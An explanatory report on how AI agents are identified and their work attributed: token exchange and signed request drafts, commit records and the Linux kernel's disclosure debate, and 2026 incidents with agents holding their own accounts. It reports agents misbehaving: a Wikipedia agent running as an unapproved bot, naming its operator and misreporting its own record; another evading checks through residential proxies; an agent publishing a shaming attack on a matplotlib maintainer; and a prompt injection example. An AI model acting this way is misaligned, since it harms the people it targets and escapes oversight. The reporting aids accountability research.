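This token shows sub-agent-3 acting after agent-1, on the secretary's authority. If the document service had logged it, the association's members could have identified the sub-agent and the agent it worked for. The server can also narrow the scope at each exchange, so a sub-agent that only needs to read a document can't change it.

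Under the standard, the earlier actors listed in the record are "informational only", and a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow an action. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also provides no way to check that authority really passed along the listed path. The login server's signature proves that the server issued this list of names, but not that agent-1 asked sub-agent-3 to do anything.

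Prasad and colleagues propose two remedies. In the simpler one, the login server is responsible for the whole chain and follows fixed rules for extending it. In the stronger one, each agent also signs a statement about its own step that links cryptographically to the steps before it, much as a git commit includes its parent's hash. A dishonest server then could not invent a step without the agent's key. These proofs help only if someone keeps them. Each token also covers just one branch, so if agent-1 starts three sub-agents, an auditor has to collect three tokens to see all three.

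McGuinness's draft addresses the other gap, that many agents share a single client identifier. An "attester", usually the agent platform, gives each instance its own identifier and vouches for it to the login server. It can also add the model's name and version. In his example, Alice's assistant updates an entry in a project tracker, and the tracker's log records Alice, the agent's session and the model "atlas 7.3". If the agent misbehaves, the tracker can report that session, and the login server can revoke its access while the platform's other agents keep working. A sub-agent must present its own evidence, and its parent stays in the chain, so an agent can't go unnoticed by handing its work to a sub-agent.

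McGuinness is frank about the weaknesses of this scheme:

- An attester that belongs to the platform is only reporting the platform's own bookkeeping. If it gives one identifier to a whole pool of agents, the login server can't detect this.
- The model in the token is the main one the platform had configured when the attester issued its evidence. Individual steps may have run on another.
- Someone who steals a user's login for the platform can start agents that the records will attribute to that user.

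Even a perfect chain doesn't show why an agent acted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the path that authority takes from the path that information takes. A user may give an agent permission to read their inbox, but strangers can put instructions for the agent in the messages, an attack known as prompt injection. The sub-agent's token would look the same whether the sub-agent had misunderstood the secretary or followed a hidden instruction in the association's document to delete the paragraph about cheques.

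### Signed web requests

Tokens work when an agent has access to an account, but agents also visit websites without logging in. Programs that do this normally send a short label, the user-agent string, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth is a proposal to identify these programs by a digital signature instead. Meunier (2025) introduced the first drafts to the IETF's web specialists in May 2025. The current version is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by employees of Google and of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites.

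According to a summary titled *Web Bot Auth*, the process works like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs selected parts of each request with the private key. It attaches the signature and a list of the parts it signed. A further line, called Signature-Agent, helps the receiving site find the public key.
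3. The receiving site, or a network such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key.
4. It checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site knows whose key signed the request, whatever the user-agent string claims.

The site then has to decide what to do with the request. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets the company publish a card stating who it is, what its agent is for and how many requests to expect. The signature can connect a request to the company that wrote the card, but the company's claims may be untrue.

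The signature identifies the company, which is often enough to deal with a program that sends too many requests, but it doesn't by itself identify the user or the instance. If an agent platform signs for a million customers with one key, a shop that receives a fraudulent order still has to ask the platform which customer was responsible.

C2PA relies on a central list of approved certification authorities, whereas Web Bot Auth lets a company publish a key on its own site. This makes it easier for small companies to take part, but a valid signature from an unfamiliar site is little help in deciding whether to trust it.

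### Where the standards stand

Only one of these mechanisms had become a published standard by late 2026.

| Mechanism | What it identifies | Who vouches for it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The user and, optionally, the agent | The login server | IETF standard |
| Signed actor chains | Each agent in the chain | The agents' own signatures and the login server | Individual draft, May 2026 |
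| Agent instance profile | The user, the instance and perhaps the model | Usually the agent platform | Individual draft, July 2026 |
| Web Bot Auth | The company that runs the agent | That company's published key | Draft adopted by an IETF working group, September 2026 |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, so the two in the table show what their authors want, not what the IETF has agreed to. Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group alone. Meunier and Major's draft is further along but could still change substantially before it becomes a standard.

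NIST's work is also at an early stage, and neither its February concept paper nor its later post sets any requirements. Like the concept paper, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft, builds on existing identity standards. Under the draft, when an agent acts for a user, the audit trail would include that user's identity.

Deployed systems lag behind the proposals. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources from 2023 to 2026 and found few documented deployments that reliably met three conditions from end to end: every consequential action can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and remains open to challenge afterwards.

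### Objections to agent IDs

The most immediate worry is tracking. If an agent presents the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a recruitment site, they can combine what they know, as advertisers do with browser cookies. Agents may reveal more than browsing history does, because they carry instructions. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of the airline sites they visited would not reveal these details.

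Short-lived identifiers reduce the privacy problem. McGuinness recommends that an identifier last only as long as one task or session and never become a lasting pseudonym for the user. Prasad and colleagues offer versions of their chain in which the next service sees only the current agent, or no chain at all, while the login server keeps the full record. However, services can't use a short-lived identifier to look up an agent's past behaviour, and such lookups were one of the main attractions of the 2024 proposals. Keeping the full record also makes the login server a tempting target for thieves. Wikipedia made a similar compromise when it hid logged-out editors' IP addresses from the public but let trusted users look them up.

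Flanagan also questions whether services need to identify anyone. A service can often check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it. This would suit a library that lends e-books to its members' agents, but it would not be enough for the residents' association, whose members may eventually need a name.

IDs could also shut people out. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no platform to issue one. If banks and shops accept only agents from a few large companies, that person will have to become a customer of one of them. Both 2024 papers point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates automatically, as a model for issuing IDs to independent users. Chan and colleagues also propose that services slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them. These are reasonable answers, but services learn little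 from a free, automatic ID about who is behind an agent, so they have an incentive to favour well-known issuers. McGuinness already expects login servers to keep lists of recognised platforms where agents register automatically.

Governments could also misuse the records. They could force a platform that can link each ID to a customer to reveal that link, for example to learn which citizens' agents have been reading about a protest. Chan and colleagues propose collecting less information about low-risk activities, and releasing names only when an investigator shows a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. These safeguards depend on courts and laws that an abusive government may control. Not collecting the information is more reliable, but it also leaves honest investigators with less to work with.

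Criminals can leave off an agent's ID. Both 2024 papers acknowledge this, and *Visibility into AI Agents* says that voluntary standards may do little about malicious use. An agent can operate a website through the same buttons as a person, and someone with a valid ID can lend it to someone without one. The usual proposal is to require IDs at services criminals can't easily avoid, such as banks and telephone companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* also suggests considering compliance when deciding how liable people are for the agents they run.

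A bank can enforce such a rule because it already verifies its customers. An open website would first have to tell agents from people. In 2024, Chan and colleagues suggested CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block programs, but only as a stopgap, because software was already getting better at solving them. The stronger alternative is to make people prove they are human, which would extend the burden of identification to them as well. Without such proof, an agent that passes for a person leaves no ID, and investigators have to rely on other traces.

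## How code repositories record the work of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

While most of those standards were still drafts, programmers were already using agents to write code, and software projects had to decide how to record the agents' work. Much of this work reaches projects through pull requests, in which someone asks the maintainers to add a set of commits. Git has no field for an AI agent, so developers name the agent as the author, mention it in the commit message, describe its work in a separate record, or leave it out.

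### Four records of the same change

Suppose Chloe asks an agent to rewrite the association's rule about parking, which takes up lines 10 to 14 of the file. The agent writes the new text, and Chloe then rewrites line 14 herself. The repository might hold any of these records:

| Convention | Entry in the repository | What a later reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as author | `Author: coding-agent[bot]` | The agent product, and perhaps, from the pull request, the person who asked for the work |
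| Agent as co-author | `Author: Chloe`, with `Co-authored-by: Coding Agent` in the message | Chloe, and the fact that an agent helped |
| Human as sole author | `Author: Chloe` | Chloe |
| Separate record | `Author: Chloe`, with a note that assigns lines 10 to 13 to a named model | Chloe, the model, the lines it wrote, and perhaps the conversation that produced them |

An agent is easiest to spot when it has its own account. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how GitHub's agent, Copilot, works. A maintainer assigns it an issue, such as a bug report, and the agent writes the code and opens a pull request. The account name `copilot-swe-agent[bot]` is one sign of its work. A Wikipedia bot's account normally identifies one operator, but this name identifies only a product with many customers, so a reader still has to find out who assigned the issue.

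A co-author line in the commit message names the agent, while the author field still names the responsible person. Because a commit's hash covers its message, nobody can remove the line from a published commit without changing the hash. But git doesn't check whether the line is true. A developer can delete it before committing, or name a model they never used. The line also doesn't show how much the agent wrote.

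If a commit lists Chloe as the sole author, it looks the same as if she had typed every word. That record is enough for a resident who wants to complain about the rule, but someone looking for other text by the same model has nothing to search for.

None of these three records identifies the instance that did the work. A separate record can if it links to Chloe's conversation with the agent.

### Recording who wrote each line

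Git blame shows which commit last changed a line, but not whether a person or a model wrote it. Cursor's *Agent Trace*, a specification proposed by the company behind an AI code editor, fills this gap with a common format that any coding tool can write. In simplified form, the record of Chloe's change might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "trace-58",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-04T14:32:00Z",
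  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "b21f" },
  "tool": { "name": "coding-agent" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "rules.txt",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the conversation)",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "model-x" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 10, "end_line": 13 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The "vcs" (version control system) line gives the commit's hash. Under each file, the record lists the conversations that contributed to it. Each conversation's entry gives the model and the lines it wrote. The record omits line 14 because Chloe wrote it.

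Line numbers shift as people edit a file. If Ben later adds three lines at the top, the agent's line 12 becomes line 15, which the record doesn't mention. A reader who wants to know who wrote line 15 therefore has to do the following:

1. Run git blame on line 15, which shows that it comes from commit b21f and was line 12 there.
2. Find the record for that commit and file.
3. Check whether line 12 falls within one of the listed ranges. It does, so the model wrote it.

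The second step can fail because developers often rewrite commits before sharing them, which changes their hashes. *agentdiff 0.1.25*, a tool that uses the format, therefore identifies each record by its own ID and treats the commit hash as extra information. The record survives the rewriting, but a reader who starts from the new commit can find it only if the tool has kept track of which record belongs to that commit.

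*Agent Trace* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports early interest from teams that need to trace AI-written code, and notes that the specification leaves storage to each tool. The *agent-trace CLI* first saves records on the developer's computer, then shares them as git notes. A git note is text attached to a commit but stored outside it, so developers can add one later without changing the commit's hash, and can delete one without leaving any sign in the commit. People who download the project don't get the notes by default.

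A later version of the first tool, *agentdiff 0.1.30*, signs its records and includes an excerpt from the prompt. The signature helps detect altered records, but it doesn't help with code that has no record. These tools connect to particular coding agents, so if Chloe copies a paragraph from a chatbot in her browser and pastes it into the file, they may not detect that a model wrote it.

### The Linux kernel's rule

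The kernel's developers argued for more than a year about how to label AI-assisted patches, and in October 2026 they agreed to drop the label. The discussion began in July 2025, when Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs* proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code in the commit message. Ryabitsev doubted this was needed, since the kernel already contained plenty of unlabeled generated material, such as automatically formatted code.

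Later that year Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, proposed a set of rules that also addressed AI tools directly. A notice marked "CRITICAL" told any "LLM or AI-powered coding assistant" to read them before contributing. The version that shipped with Linux 7.0, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, asked for a line naming the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Its example was:

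`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The rules also forbid agents from adding a sign-off, and this part is still in force. According to the Linux kernel documentation, only humans can legally certify the Developer's Certificate of Origin, the statement that a sign-off certifies. The person who submits AI-written code must review all of it, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Even if an agent finds and fixes a bug, that person must submit the fix. If an agent could sign off, nobody would be responsible for the legal promise, which was also the problem with the Minnesota patches.

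An agent running on a developer's computer could add a sign-off in the developer's name, and the commit would look the same as if the developer had reviewed the code.

In April 2026 a contributor named Blake proposed an optional "Acted-By" line carrying a digital signature. He withdrew it after Ryabitsev pointed out that the signature would become invalid for most patches, even if nobody had tampered with them. The signature covered the tree hash, which depends on every file in the project. Kernel developers send patches by email, and maintainers often apply them to a different version of the code, which changes the hash.

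### The dispute over disclosure

Developers disagreed about what the "Assisted-by" line was for. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, remembered two reasons for recording the model. If a court ruled against a model on copyright, developers could find the commits it might have tainted, and if a model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw, they could look for that flaw too. He didn't know whether the record would ever be useful for either purpose.

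Christian Brauner, another maintainer, considered the model names free advertising for AI companies. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated Brauner's proposal to shorten the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". The kernel project adopted the shorter form for a time, although it no longer helped with Corbet's two cases. Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had done, for example "design, codegen, tests", which would have given a reviewer more information than the model's name.

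Jeff Layton wanted to remove the disclosure requirement because many people ignored it and nobody had a clear use for the data. Kroah-Hartman objected that, although he didn't care which model a contributor named, he wanted to know when to review a patch as AI-written. According to Lorenzo Stoakes, disclosure also makes conversations easier, since contributors can get upset when a reviewer is the first to mention AI. Reviewers had good reason to want a way to sort patches. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* that one gave up reviewing memory management code because of the volume of poor AI submissions.

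Other developers doubted that the rule could work. One participant in the discussion wrote that if a contributor denies using AI, "there is no definite proof", however obvious the signs. Corbet had also heard from at least one maintainer who deleted the lines from patches before applying them. A commit might therefore lack the line because the contributor used no AI, didn't know the rule, or chose to hide their use of AI, or because a maintainer deleted it.

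Some projects want contributors to disclose AI use, but not in the repository's permanent history. Kubernetes, which makes software for running programs across many computers, requires contributors to say when they have used AI. But it forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" line, according to a report that a kernel developer quoted on the mailing list. Reviewers can therefore use the disclosure to decide how closely to read a change, but people who download the repository later won't find it there.

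The kernel's maintainers made a similar choice at their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives the figures behind the decision. About 10% of changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to its seventh test release (1,884 of 18,533) carried the line disclosing AI use. Dave Airlie, a maintainer at the summit, guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Even if AI had helped with only half of the changes, four out of five AI-assisted changes would have lacked the line.

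In September Torvalds had joked that AI was to blame for the unusual size of an early 7.3 test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, wrote that the kernel already had a tag that could settle the question. Given the figures above, counting the tags would at best have given a minimum for AI use in that release.

Kroah-Hartman now supported removal too, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel should still state what it expects, even if some people ignore it. Torvalds replied sarcastically that developers might as well have to give up compilers. He expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. That week, he himself submitted ten patches whose implementation and tests Claude Code had written under his direction,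 according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Reviewers found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, through the usual code review.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. Participants at the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. The cover letter does not become part of the commits, so later readers would have to look for it in the mailing list's archive. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the decision, warns that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused a defect. It also argues that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable in the US, where AI output has no copyright, because nobody will know which parts people wrote. The second claim goes too far, since people wrote most of the kernel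 before these tools existed.

Torvalds is right that the line did little to show who is responsible for a patch, because the sign-off already names that person. The warning about defects is more convincing. After the Minnesota affair, developers could identify the university's commits, mainly by email address, and re-examine them. If a popular model turned out to introduce a particular flaw, they would have no similar list of commits made with it. The old line appeared on a tenth of commits, so it would have given them only a partial list.

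### Counting agents' pull requests

Researchers who study coding agents rely on the same kinds of markers. AIDev, the largest collection, identifies agents' pull requests by the account that opened them, labels that the agent's platform adds automatically, or commit information that indicates a non-human author. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the dataset with 456,535 pull requests from five agents. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 90% of them, although it had been available only since May 2025. *AIDev* (2026) reports that the collection had grown to 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories.

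Most of these repositories are little known. In the first collection, only 2,686 of Codex's 411,621 pull requests were in projects with more than 500 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. For Cognition's agent Devin, the figure was 2,729 of 24,893. Codex therefore does not dominate in popular projects, where an outside maintainer is more likely to review the work.

Later studies mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) filtered this subset further and calculated how often maintainers accepted each agent's work:

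| Agent | Pull requests in the subset | Left after filtering | Accepted, of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 2,194 | 68.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,252 | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 139 | 71.9% |

These rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes and how it averages them. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also ranks Codex first, with an average acceptance rate of 83% across task types, but gives Copilot only 45%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses a statistical model that ranks Claude Code first. The odds of maintainers merging its work were about 3.6 times those for Copilot, but its lead over Codex could have been due to chance. Acceptance differs between agents in these studies, but the ranking is a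 weak basis for choosing one for a project.

The counts are also a poor guide to how much people use each agent. Copilot can open a pull request from its own account, which clearly identifies it. Developers run Claude Code directly, often in a terminal, and can submit the result under their own names. If they leave no marker of the agent, AIDev's methods cannot detect it. Claude Code's 459 pull requests are only those that researchers could identify, and the number of others is unknown.

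Missing markers can also distort acceptance rates. Suppose developers use an agent for 1,000 pull requests and remove the marker from half of them, mostly the ones they have checked and improved. Maintainers accept 400 of the 500 unmarked pull requests and 300 of the 500 marked ones. The true acceptance rate is 70%, but a study based on markers would report 60%. If developers instead removed the marker from their careless work, the study would overestimate the rate. A larger dataset wouldn't correct either error, because it would leave out the same kind of pull request.

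## AI agents with their own accounts in human communities, early 2026

In early 2026, some AI agents began joining volunteer communities with their own accounts. Several ran on OpenClaw, software that prompts a language model at set intervals so it can look for tasks without a new request from its user. A separate account separates the agent's actions from its operator's. But almost anyone can open an account, and the name on it doesn't show who runs the agent or whether an agent is using the account.

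### TomWikiAssist

A new Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March, writing about AI safety and long-term forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the account's later claim to have written the articles "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". *TomWikiAssist*, an issue of the newsletter The Wikipedian, calls "Long Bets" a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. Patrollers, the volunteers who check new articles, recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

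When an editor called SecretSpectre contacted the account, it replied that it was an AI agent using Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw software, according to ForkLog. It also put a notice on its user page promising to "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of whatever it added, although an AI agent can't be held liable for libel.

One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop responding. The account stopped posting. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked it for running as an unapproved bot.

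Less than a week later Lebleu asked on the account's talk page, which blocked users can normally still edit, what the agent had been for. It answered at length the next day and included the full name of the person it described as its operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns", citing three of Wikipedia's rules:

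- It cited the rule on civility because an editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot.
- It cited the rule on harassment because editors had used the string to stop it from taking part in the discussion.
- It cited the rule on personal attacks because editors had asked who its operator was, although it had already named him.

The block prevented the agent from filing the complaint on the proper noticeboard, so it asked an uninvolved editor to do so. The agent then lost access to its talk page as well, and continued posting on a blog hosted on GitHub and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

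The editor the agent had accused wanted to know why the string had worked only once. The agent's code was public on GitHub, and the commits contained evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. Without the commits, editors might have concluded that the agent had switched to another model or that a person had been typing all along. The commits are good evidence that the code changed but weaker evidence of who changed it, since an agent with access to its own code could commit under its operator's name.

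### The operator's name

Wikipedia strictly enforces a rule against "outing", or publishing another user's real identity, though people may reveal their own names. The rule is based on the assumption that the person typing knows whose name it is and can decide whether to publish it. If the account belongs to the operator, the operator has arguably outed himself. If the agent counts as a separate participant, it has outed someone else, but warning or punishing it would be pointless. The Wikipedian asked whether any human was responsible for the disclosure, and whether it mattered if the name was correct. Wikipedia's rules did not resolve either question.

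An agent's statement about who operates it is weak evidence. A model can invent a name or repeat one it found in a file. An operator with a grudge can instruct an agent to name someone else, and the edit history will look the same. If editors had treated the name as established, they could have blamed someone uninvolved.

In this case the attribution became reliable when the agent's operator confirmed it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial technology firm Covexent, told 404 Media that he ran the agent. He said he had set it to work because Wikipedia was missing important material. He called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to find out who was behind the account.

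The agent's statements about its own work were no more dependable. In a blog post on 12 March, it said it had "been editing for weeks" before anyone objected, but by The Wikipedian's dates it had been editing for less than a week. It described itself as editing "at scale", whereas in The Wikipedian's view it had kept to a human pace. The blog post also left out the conduct complaint.

It is also unclear how much the agent decided for itself. According to its blog, Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes without his approval. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, though many readers took its angry blog posts as the most striking sign of independence. The edits and the posts may therefore have had different origins, although the agent published both under its own name.

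### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind. It added AI-generated text to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and never disclosed what it was. It connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through other people's home internet connections, so a volunteer using CheckUser to look up its IP addresses would have found households that had no part in the editing. The account stopped responding and an administrator blocked it.

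Editors learned much less about HermeneuticMind than about TomWikiAssist, which had disclosed nearly everything they knew about it. They had no name, model or public code for HermeneuticMind. They could not be sure it was an agent, since a person pasting text from a chatbot through the same proxies would have left a similar history. Their evidence was enough for a block, but they would have had trouble recognising the operator's next account.

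Some editors also wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke. In a discussion that had been running since mid-February about agents, one of these editors argued that the answer made "no meaningful difference in how we proceed" and that any participant could probably run an agent on Wikipedia undetected.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

When TomWikiAssist appeared, the English Wikipedia already had a short guideline on AI writing. Under the version of 24 November 2025, editors should not use language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version did not cover using a model to rewrite existing articles.

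On 20 March 2026 editors replaced it with a broader rule that Lebleu had proposed. *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (Maiberg) reports a vote of 40 to 2, which is consistent with the figure of "more than 40 editors" for the discussion in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The rule prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for small improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance. The first exception originally covered "refinements", but by 27 March the wording had changed to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

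TomWikiAssist was only one reason for the change, as editors had been arguing about AI text for months. But Lebleu told Adair the rule was meant for agents as well as people, because an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person using the same model.

Enforcing the rule again requires editors to work out whether an agent made an edit. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that some people naturally write like the models. Editors therefore need more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions, and the guideline advises them to consider the account's recent edits and whether the text complies with Wikipedia's main content policies. This protects innocent writers, but it also makes an undisclosed agent hard to sanction if its claims match its sources, even though its edits break the rule.

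The English Wikipedia does not appear to have adopted a separate rule for agents since then. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, said in June that "we would not let it edit directly", according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. He was expressing his own view, since volunteers set the editing rules. For now, the March rule applies when an agent writes text, and the bot policy applies when it edits without approval.

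### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

A month before TomWikiAssist, another OpenClaw agent published an attack, by name, on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib. In February 2026, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request with a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the request because the issue was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

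The account replied with a link to a blog post, dated 11 February, that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Shambaugh's summary, which describes the post's author as an agent "of unknown ownership" that was trying to shame him into accepting its code.

The account's public traces pointed to its software but did not identify its owner. Willison (2026) noticed a run of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the profile, which suggested OpenClaw because the project uses crustaceans as its emblem. The Longterm Wiki traced the account's name to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who described more than a thousand species of crustacean. It also counted 28 repositories, 26 of them copies of other people's projects, mostly in computational chemistry and scientific Python. These projects might reflect the operator's profession, but the model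 might equally have picked them itself.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh's account of the message, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes a setup that would have hindered most attempts at tracing. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not access or leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, which meant that an investigator with one provider's logs would have seen only part of its activity.

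The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed neither to have commissioned the post nor to have read it before publication. This can't be checked from the public record, which would look the same in at least four cases:

| Who decided on the attack | What the operator would have done |
|---|---|
| The operator alone | Written the post and published it through the agent's account |
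| The operator, with the agent as writer | Told the agent to attack Shambaugh |
| The agent, following general instructions | Told it beforehand to be combative, or to defend its work in public |
| The agent, without any such prompting | Told it only to contribute code |

A reader of Schneier's blog made the same objection, that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The standing instructions and the transcript of the run could have distinguished most of these cases, but the operator held them and had a reason to play down their own role. The operator's denial, if true, rules out the first two rows. It doesn't distinguish the third from the fourth, and that difference matters a good deal for preventing a repeat.

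The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why. Even if the operator did nothing to prompt the attack, they were responsible for leaving the agent online.

An Ars Technica article about the case then attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he guessed that the reporters had used a chatbot that made up plausible quotations when it could not open his blog, which blocks AI agents. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

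### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum that opened on 28 January 2026, was meant only for AI agents, but it could not keep people out. Its members appeared to found a religion, debate their own consciousness and declare hostility to humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts what security researchers and journalists found within days. Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. An unsecured database let outsiders post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

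Since every account claimed to be an agent, Li looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook normally run every four hours or more and decide each time whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, but a person can prompt it at any time, which can make the intervals less even. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their average.

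Suppose two accounts each post five times in 16 hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and the second leaves gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours. Both average 4 hours between posts, but the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours for the first and 5.8 for the second. Dividing by the average gives coefficients of variation of 0.18 and 1.44. Li would classify the first account as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

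The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Of 55,932 agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough for the calculation.

| Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

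Li also looked for the first accounts to post about six viral themes. None of the themes had a clearly autonomous origin. Four showed signs of human involvement, mostly irregular posting times by the accounts that started them. The site's suggestions to agents had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

Li tested the method using the security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours at the start of February. When the site reopened, every agent needed its owner to log it in again, so if irregular accounts had people paying close attention to them, they should have come back first. They did, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. The second figure is puzzling, because 54.8% of the accounts in the main analysis were irregular, and using that share as the baseline makes the difference considerably smaller. The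 test also shows only that somebody was quick to restore these accounts, and an attentive owner may log an agent in and then leave the writing to it.

The shutdown could have distorted the measurement by making regular agents look human-influenced. If an agent posted exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap while the site was down, its coefficient over ten normal intervals and the long one would be about 1.5. Leaving the gap out of the calculation would avoid this error.

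Li also searched the posts for promotional language and similar markers, and examined the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners. Neither was significantly associated with regular or irregular posting, so neither supports the timing evidence. Li takes this to mean that the signals measure different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but the shutdown remains the main support for the method.

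Later work on Moltbook gives stronger reasons for caution. *Form Without Function* (2026) analysed the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of its data. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, with a coefficient of 0.7 or more, yet the typical gap between actions was under four minutes. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person typing. These figures show that a program's timing can be very irregular. They do not directly refute Li's classification, because they combine posts with comments, whereas he deliberately used posts alone.

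*Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary reasons why an agent's timing may be irregular. An agent may wake early because another account has mentioned it, or retry after the site has limited its requests. Its owner's laptop may shut down, or its budget for model calls may run out. It may also wake on time and decide not to post. The paper concludes that regular timing can settle the question, while irregular timing is only evidence.

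Regular timing is good evidence that a program published the posts, but an owner may have written the exact words and scheduled them. Li's 15.3% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many of the classified accounts ran on an undisturbed timer, but the 54.8% is a poor estimate of how many had people behind their posts.

Timing was more convincing for linking accounts to each other. Li found four accounts that had produced 32% of all comments and were coordinated to within a second. Unrelated owners would be very unlikely to post that closely together by chance, so the four accounts probably had a common operator, much like sockpuppets on Wikipedia. The timestamps don't show who that operator was.

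### Approval, bans and judging the conduct

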